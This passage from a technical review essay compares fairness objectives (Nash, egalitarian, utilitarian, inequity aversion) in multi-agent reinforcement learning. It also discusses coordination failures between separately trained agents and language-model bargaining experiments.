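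Both studies also take the logarithm of an agent's expected payoff from a given starting position, and then average over starting positions. They therefore evaluate welfare after the starting position is known (ex post) but before later chance events (ex ante). Like other ex post rules, this objective can rank one policy above another that gives every agent a higher expected payoff.

### Penalising the gaps between agents

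Another approach changes each agent's own reward so that the agent dislikes inequality. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this model of human behaviour in 1999, and Edward Hughes and colleagues brought *inequity aversion* to learning agents in 2018. With two agents, agent 1's modified payoff is

- u₁ − b(u₁ − u₂) if it is ahead
- u₁ − c(u₂ − u₁) if it is behind,

where b and c set how much it minds each kind of gap.

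This need not maximise either the Nash product or the smallest gain. If b and c are both 0.5 in the concert game, agent 1 values Bach at 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and Stravinsky at 2, so it still prefers Bach. Agent 2 values Bach at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it prefers Stravinsky more strongly than before. The agents still disagree, and the model has no rule for settling the disagreement. Agent 2 would even prefer payoffs of (0.9, 0.9) to (4, 1), although both agents would get less. The egalitarian and Nash rules both rank (4, 1) higher.

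The word "egalitarian" sometimes refers to a penalty on unequal rewards. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), Dong, Li and colleagues trained agents to balance their own reward, the average reward and a term called egalitarianism. That term is minus the average squared difference between each agent's reward and the group's mean, calculated at every step. If two agents take turns picking one apple per step, the penalty is 1/4 at each step, the same as if one agent picked them all. The penalty is zero if nobody picks anything.

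Their agents could choose whether to join a *federation*, which combines the members' policies into shared ones and pulls each member's policy towards them. In CleanUp and Harvest, with three and five agents, this method and a variant with several local federations earned the highest total rewards in the main comparison. Rewards were also about as even as in an earlier system that made every agent join. But the local variant has no egalitarian term. Its members exchange policy parameters or updates, which probably makes them behave similarly and earn similar rewards, so even rewards are weak evidence that an egalitarian objective produced them.

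Dong and colleagues also tested agents trained on the minimum reward, but they failed to learn an efficient policy in either game. This result may not count against the egalitarian rule, because a 2021 study suggests another explanation.

### Training on the smallest payoff

*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) compares two ways of using the minimum. One adds up the smallest reward at each step. The other estimates each agent's long-run payoff, then takes the smallest. Only one agent can pick a given apple, so the smallest reward at most steps is zero, and the first method gives the agents almost nothing to learn from.

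In an experiment with five agents in Harvest, selfish agents exhausted the orchard and picked about 200 apples per episode. Agents trained on the sum of long-run payoffs picked more than 800. Agents trained on the smallest long-run payoff picked slightly fewer but shared them much more evenly. When the researchers trained agents on the smallest payoff at each step instead, performance fell sharply, and under one family of learning algorithms the agents did no better than selfish ones.

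The same researchers tested two agents in a game called Eldorado, in which agents gather food and water, can attack each other to steal supplies, and get a reward for surviving 1,000 steps or a penalty for dying sooner. Selfish agents survived for about 800 steps on average. With one type of learning algorithm, agents trained on the sum had a higher average, but mostly because one agent took all the resources and far outlived the other. When trained on the minimum, both agents survived for nearly 1,000 steps, so the fair objective again produced a higher total than the sum did. With a different type of algorithm, both objectives succeeded and neither agent exploited the other, which again suggests that the unequal outcome came from the learning process rather than the welfare function.

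One failure in Eldorado came from how the researchers recorded rewards. Some baselines gave each agent the sum of both agents' rewards at each step. An agent that died first never received the penalty for the other's death, so the agents competed to die first.

The method of Ivanov and colleagues compares only the payoffs still to come at each step. It ignores what each agent has already received, which the egalitarian rule has to take into account. This matters less in a long game like Harvest, where every agent has many apples still to come. The two 2026 studies avoid the problem by weighting each agent according to its expected payoff from the start of the episode.

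### Objectives that favour the worst-off by degrees

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a method that works with any welfare function whose gradient can be computed. Each agent has two networks. The first learns to increase the agent's own reward. The second takes as input the first network's suggested action and the neighbours' estimated payoffs, and learns to increase the group's welfare. Agents mostly follow the first network early in training, and by the halfway point they act using only the second.

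The researchers tried two objectives: generalised Gini welfare, and alpha-fairness with α = 0.9, which is close to Nash welfare. The Gini objective gave the worst-off agent a weight of 1/2, the next worst-off 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so with ten agents, a unit for the worst-off counts 512 times as much as a unit for the best-off.

The main test was Matthew Effect, a game in which ten agents of different sizes grow larger and faster as they collect resources. The two-network design did better than a single network trained on the same welfare function, on both the total and the fairness measures. It also beat FEN, an earlier method that rewards agents for keeping their payoffs close to the group's average. With the Gini weights, the design achieved a higher total, a higher minimum and a smaller spread than FEN. With α = 0.9, it could beat FEN on the total and the minimum but not on the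 spread.

Two more realistic tasks had negative rewards, for which alpha-fairness is undefined without an added constant, so only the Gini objective could be used directly. In one, nine agents controlled traffic lights, and the reward was minus the waiting time at each crossing. In the other, 16 computers shared a data-centre network. The Gini teams achieved the lowest waiting times at the crossings and kept both total and minimum bandwidth high in the data centre.

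Later results were less favourable. Dong and colleagues used both versions as baselines in Matthew Effect and two similar games, where both versions earned lower totals than agents trained selfishly. In one of the games, though, they shared rewards more evenly than the federations did.

The success of the two-network design fits the finding that an altruism level of 0.7 worked better than 1 in CleanUp. Similarly, Ivanov and colleagues found that one type of agent in Eldorado did best with equal weight on its own payoff and on the sum. An agent that can't yet earn anything has little to share, so some selfish training may help it get started. In Harvest, however, the total kept rising as Ivanov and colleagues reduced the weight on selfish reward, although the distribution could become less fair.

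### How to read the fairness scores

Most of these studies measure fairness by the Gini index or by the standard deviation of payoffs divided by their mean. The Gini index for n agents is the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2n times the total payoff. Payoffs of (10, 10) have an index of 0 and (20, 30) an index of 0.1, so the first pair is fairer by this measure, even though the second is better under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules.

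A method can achieve a small spread by making all agents equally badly off. Zimmer and colleagues suspected that FEN's small spread came partly from its low efficiency. In their data-centre task, a fixed policy that gave every computer the same bandwidth had the smallest spread.

Reporting the total alongside the Gini index helps, but the two together don't show how the worst-off agent did. Suppose one team of three gets (4, 13, 13) and another gets (7, 7, 16). Both have a total of 30 and a Gini index of 0.2, but the worst-off agent gets 4 in the first team and 7 in the second, and the products of the payoffs are 676 and 784. Both 2026 studies evaluated their teams mainly by total apples and the Gini index, though the fair teams were maximising neither. The smallest payoff and the sum of the payoffs' logarithms would have been easy to calculate from the same data.

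In both 2026 studies, the shaded bands on the curves show the highest and lowest scores within a moving window of training. They don't show how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the team from scratch, so a small difference between two curves could be chance.

### Nash against egalitarian training

None of these five studies trains one team to maximize Nash welfare and another to maximize the smallest payoff in the same environment. The table lists the comparisons they made.

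| Study | Environment and agents | Objectives | Total | Worst-off or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, first study | CleanUp, 7 | Nash, sum | About 120 and 40 apples | Gini far lower for Nash |
| Xu and colleagues, second study | CleanUp and Harvest | α of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, sum | Similar in CleanUp, slightly higher for fair teams in Harvest | Gini lower for fair teams |
| Dong and colleagues | CleanUp and Harvest, 3 and 5 | Federations, minimum, average | Highest for federations, minimum failed | Spread small for federations |
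| Zimmer and colleagues | Matthew Effect, 10 | Gini weights, α = 0.9, FEN | Higher than FEN for both | Minimum higher than FEN for both |
| Ivanov and colleagues | Harvest, 5 | Minimum, sum, selfish | Slightly under the sum's 800 or more, selfish about 200 | More even for the minimum than for the sum |

The Matthew Effect experiment comes closest to a direct test, because it used the same networks for a rule that strongly favours the worst-off and a rule close to Nash. The first rule had the smaller spread, since it beat FEN on that measure and the second did not. Zimmer and colleagues concluded only that the two rules balance efficiency and equity differently. In the second CleanUp study, raising α from 1 to 1.5 made the objective more egalitarian, and the difficulty of training stood out.

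CleanUp and Harvest are also poorly suited to showing differences between the rules. All the agents have the same abilities and earn one point per apple. If some division of labour produces the most apples, the agents can take turns in each role and share the largest total equally, apart from the time lost in switching. All three rules then favour nearly the same outcome, so differences between the trained teams mostly reflect how easy each objective is to learn. Xu, Braud and colleagues add that their seven agents put too little pressure on the supply of apples for scarcity to matter much.

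The shared unit also avoids disputes about scale, since an apple counts the same for every agent, and picking no apples is an obvious zero. If one of two agents instead earned three points per apple, the Nash and egalitarian rules would divide a fixed supply differently, as they did with the eight identical goods. An experimenter could make this change by editing one line of the reward function.

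## Agents trained separately on different welfare functions

The agents in CleanUp and Harvest learned together, so they could adjust to each other. Agents that act for different companies or governments may not meet until after training. If one developer trains its agent to maximise the sum of payoffs and another trains its agent to maximise the smallest payoff, the agents may fail to cooperate even though both rules are defensible.

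Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. They define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. The usual rules agree in symmetric problems, so the disagreement matters in *asymmetric* ones, such as the concert game, where the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky.

Suppose agent 1's developer chose the sum and agent 2's developer chose the minimum. Agent 1 goes to Bach, agent 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0. They would also get 0 if the developers swapped rules, because agent 1 would go to Stravinsky, which agent 2 prefers, and agent 2 would go to Bach, which agent 1 prefers.

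### Self-play and cross-play

Stastny and colleagues tested trained agents in a repeated version of the concert game and in a new grid game, the *asymmetric bargaining Coin Game*. Two coins appear on the grid at a time. The agents can pick up a Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, while only the agent of the matching colour can pick up a Disagreement coin. Their total payoff is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one agent more than the other. Under a rule that also values equality, the disadvantaged agent can sometimes take its Disagreement coin.

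The experiments used two learning algorithms. The first, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), trains a pair of policies to maximise a welfare function given as input, and each agent switches to a punishment policy if its partner seems to be defecting. The second, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent considers how its own update will affect what the other learns next, and separate training runs can settle on different outcomes.

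*Self-play* pairs two policies from the same training run, and *cross-play* pairs policies from different runs. To compare games with different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues computed a normalised score. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculated

(w(result) − w(disagreement)) / (highest possible w − w(disagreement)),

and kept the largest of these numbers. In the repeated concert game, always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky both score 1, because each is best under one of the functions. Constant mismatches score 0.

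An earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (2021), gives the average payoffs per round in the repeated concert game, from 40 training runs.

| Policies | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT, both maximising the sum | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| amTFT, both averse to inequality | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| amTFT, one of each | not applicable | (0.00, 0.00) |
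| LOLA | (2.69, 1.34) | (1.30, 0.70) |

When both amTFT agents maximised the sum, training them separately lowered their total by about 3 percent. When their welfare functions differed, they lost their entire total, regardless of which agent had which function. In cross-play, the LOLA agents did slightly worse than two agents that each choose by tossing its own coin, which would average (1.5, 0.75). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained with either algorithm usually cooperated in cross-play too.

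These experiments are only indirect evidence about a clash between the Nash and egalitarian rules, because the two explicit objectives were the sum and an *inequity-averse* function, which subtracts β times the gap between the agents' recent rewards from the sum. If we apply that function to the final payoffs instead, it equals

(1 + β) × (smaller payoff) + (1 − β) × (larger payoff).

For β up to 1, this welfare function is a generalised Gini rule, and at β = 1 it equals twice the smallest payoff. It ranks Stravinsky above Bach when β exceeds 1/3. The experiment therefore resembles a conflict between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

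The LOLA runs come closer to including the Nash rule. Their self-play payoffs clustered around (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1.5). The last is the Nash outcome, which agents reach by alternating between the concerts. The draft doesn't report separate results for an alternating agent paired with one that always chose Stravinsky. If neither reacted to the other, they would meet at Stravinsky every second round and average (1, 1), half of what each would get if both always went there.

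In the Coin Game, a mismatched pair's score depended on which agent had which welfare function. Two amTFT agents with the same function scored 0.82 if they maximised the sum and 0.95 if they were averse to inequality. Mismatched pairs scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because only one arrangement leads to punishment. If the disadvantaged agent takes a Disagreement coin for the sake of equality, its sum-maximising partner sees a defection and retaliates. A disadvantaged agent that maximises the sum leaves that coin alone, so its inequity-averse partner has nothing to punish.

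The size of the loss also depends on the form of punishment. The original amTFT switches to a selfish policy when the partner defects, but Stastny and colleagues used a policy that minimises the partner's reward. A milder response might have raised the score of 0.12. They also discarded runs of the concert game in which agents trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky. Without this filter, the developers' choice of function would have predicted behaviour less reliably.

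### An agent that can change its rule

An amTFT agent in the concert game doesn't interpret a mismatch as defection, but it has no other way to respond to it either. In the Coin Game it sometimes treats a partner's attempt at fairness as cheating. To address both problems, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The resulting *norm-adaptive* agent works as follows:

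1. It picks a function from its set, at random or in order of preference, and follows the policy trained for that function.
2. If its partner does something unexpected, it checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, it picks again from its own set.
3. If no such function explains the partner's behaviour, it treats the behaviour as defection and punishes it.

If both agents hold the same two functions and pick again at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching on every attempt. On average, they fail once before they agree.

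In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of welfare functions had none in common. Flexibility also helped in the Coin Game, where an inequity-averse agent paired with one that maximised the sum had scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when either the other agent alone or both agents did.

Stastny and colleagues claim that adding welfare functions to one agent's set never leaves either agent worse off. In the concert game, this holds if the partner follows a single fixed function, but it can fail if the partner is also flexible. An agent 2 that accepts only Stravinsky gets a payoff of 2 with a flexible partner. If it also accepts Bach, the pair ends up at Bach half the time and agent 2's average payoff falls to 1.5.

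### Why flexibility invites exploitation

The draft illustrates this problem with a protocol. Before the game, each agent announces which welfare functions it will accept. If the sets overlap, the agents pick a function at random from the overlap. Otherwise, they use incompatible default policies. The table shows the payoffs in the concert game.

| | Agent 2 accepts only the sum | Agent 2 accepts only inequity aversion | Agent 2 accepts both |
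|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts only the sum | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Agent 1 accepts only inequity aversion | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1 accepts both | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

If both agents accept both functions, they reach the Nash outcome. But agent 1 could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the sum, and agent 2 could raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on inequity aversion. If both insist, both get 0. Each agent gains by insisting if the other insists with probability below 1/3. In one equilibrium, each agent insists with probability 1/3, so the talks fail one time in nine.

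In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a house buyer whose agent has no authority to pay more than $16,000. The buyer wins if the seller knows this, unless the seller has made an incompatible commitment. A trained policy can work like such a commitment.

Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how well two insistent agents can do. Suppose agent 1's policy belongs to an equilibrium that leads to Bach and agent 2's belongs to one that leads to Stravinsky. Agent 1 gets 2 in the Stravinsky equilibrium, and by the definition of an equilibrium, no other policy would give it more against agent 2's policy, so it can get at most 2 in cross-play. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can get at most 1. Each agent therefore does no better than it would by giving in completely.

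If the agents do better than (2, 1), at least one of their policies is exploitable. If agent 1 gets more than 2, it has found a better response to agent 2's policy than accepting Stravinsky. An agent 1 that was supposed to accept Stravinsky could use the same response, so agent 2's policy no longer supports the Stravinsky equilibrium. If agent 2 gets more than 1, agent 1's policy is exploitable for the same reason, and better communication can't remove this trade-off between doing better than (2, 1) and avoiding exploitation.

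In the general form of the bound, each agent gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules. Stastny and colleagues state this for any two rules, but their argument works only if each agent follows the rule it prefers. If agent 1 aims for Stravinsky and agent 2 for Bach, the equilibrium conditions only limit their payoffs to 4 and 2, which are the most each agent could get anyway. The Coin Game pairing that scored 0.92 may be such a case.

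Insistent agents can also do much worse than the bound. Stastny and colleagues show that some agents whose policies are optimal under their own welfare functions end up punishing each other forever. In the concert game, agent 1 punishes agent 2 by always going to Bach, and agent 2 punishes agent 1 by always going to Stravinsky, so they repeat the mismatch that started the dispute.

### Accepting a worse bargain without rewarding insistence

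Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a way to avoid a total failure to cooperate in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept less than its fair share only if its partner also gets less than the agent considers fair for the partner. In his example, one player thinks (12, 12) is fair, the other thinks (11, 13) is fair, and both get 8 if they don't cooperate. The first player should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward the partner for its different idea of fairness. But the first player can accept (10, 11), because the partner would have done better by agreeing to (12, 12).

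Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler version, in which each player gets what the *other* player considers fair for it. If agent 1 considers Bach fair and agent 2 considers Stravinsky fair, the result is (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. The agents could reach it by going to Bach together, going to Stravinsky together, or deliberately missing each other, each with probability 1/3.

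The same idea applies to the Nash and egalitarian rules, which the experiments didn't compare. If agent 1 follows the Nash rule and agent 2 the egalitarian rule, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1.5. The agents would have to fail to coordinate one time in six. They would have to fail less often if their ideas of fairness were closer.

One objection to Armstrong's version is that an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what it considers fair for its partner, so a slightly spiteful agent could be much less generous without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version lowers the partner's payoff a little at each step away from what the agent considers fair, which gives the partner a reason to be moderate. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. All these schemes require agents to know what their partners will accept,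 and Yudkowsky assumes they can read each other's source code.

### Agreeing in advance

The developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before training. Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents that can discuss which axioms to accept. Agreeing on Pareto optimality and impartiality alone wouldn't settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky. Stronger lists of axioms each single out one rule, so a developer that knows which rule benefits its agent can argue for the axioms that lead to it. Discussing axioms is most useful if the developers care about the principles, or if they must choose before they know which side their agents will be on.

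Choosing a bargaining procedure raises the same difficulty, because different procedures can favor different solutions. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) describes a result by Eric van Damme in which players who start from different solution concepts converge on the Nash solution if their attitudes to risk meet certain conditions. But *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) reviews two other procedures, one by Walter Bossert and Guofu Tan and one by Youngsub Chun, in which players do best to aim for the egalitarian solution.

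Agents trained on the same welfare function may still fail to cooperate. Two agents that maximise Nash welfare by alternating between concerts will never meet if one starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky. Agents can also measure gains from different benchmarks and so aim for different outcomes under the same rule. The experiments assumed that each agent knew its partner's rewards, but a developer may have reason to misreport them.

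Researchers who study *zero-shot coordination* ask how much agents need to agree on in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which agents agree on a learning rule, train separately and then play together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to policies that language models write as computer programs. The models share only a written rule, and a critic checks each player's program against that rule without seeing the other player's program. This research uses games in which all players receive the same payoff, so any rule that works is equally good for everyone. In the concert game, the developers would first have to bargain over the rule.

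### Language models that meet in bargaining games

Tests with language models show that pairing different systems can help as well as hurt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) measured how often pairs of models chose the outcome with the largest total payoff. The average was 0.63 when a model played a copy of itself and 0.57 when it played a different model. The largest drop, 13 percentage points, was in the prisoner's dilemma. But mixed pairs did 6 points better in Battle of the Sexes, the older name for games like the concert game. Two copies of a model often fail to coordinate there because each chooses the outcome it prefers, while a mixed pair can coordinate if one model chooses the outcome its partner prefers. *GT-HarmBench* calculated the mixed results by combining answers from the self-play runs, so no model could react to its partner.

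*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found a similar advantage in negotiations between models. When the negotiators' goals conflicted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini achieved 79.8 percent joint efficiency together, compared with 68.2 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played itself and 63.7 percent when GPT-5 Mini did. The advantage shrank as their goals became more compatible.

Agents can also do worse in cross-play for reasons other than different ideas of fairness. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. But one small model defected and its partners defected in response, so every pairing with it ended in mutual defection.

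Letting models talk may not solve the problem. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), GPT-4o agents playing a repeated Battle of the Sexes coordinated less well with messages than without them. How well agents coordinate without messages can also vary widely between models. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated.

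None of these tests gives one model the Nash rule and its partner the egalitarian rule. Some use games in which the two rules agree. For example, the Battle of the Sexes in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has payoffs of (10, 7) or (7, 10), so both rules recommend choosing between the two outcomes by flipping a shared fair coin. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, treats the choice of negotiating model as a move in a larger game and looks for that game's equilibria. A developer could use this method to decide how flexible an agent should be.

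Platforms where agents meet can also change the incentives without changing the agents' objectives. Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports tests of six language models, scored from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). The average score was 0.072 without either mechanism, 0.695 when the models could delegate their choices to a mediator, and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that transferred payoffs between them. In theory, such mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. In the concert game, this includes both concerts and every lottery between them, so the agents would still have to choose one. The models in Tewolde's tests chose contracts by making proposals and voting, and agents with different welfare functions could instead disagree about which contract to choose.
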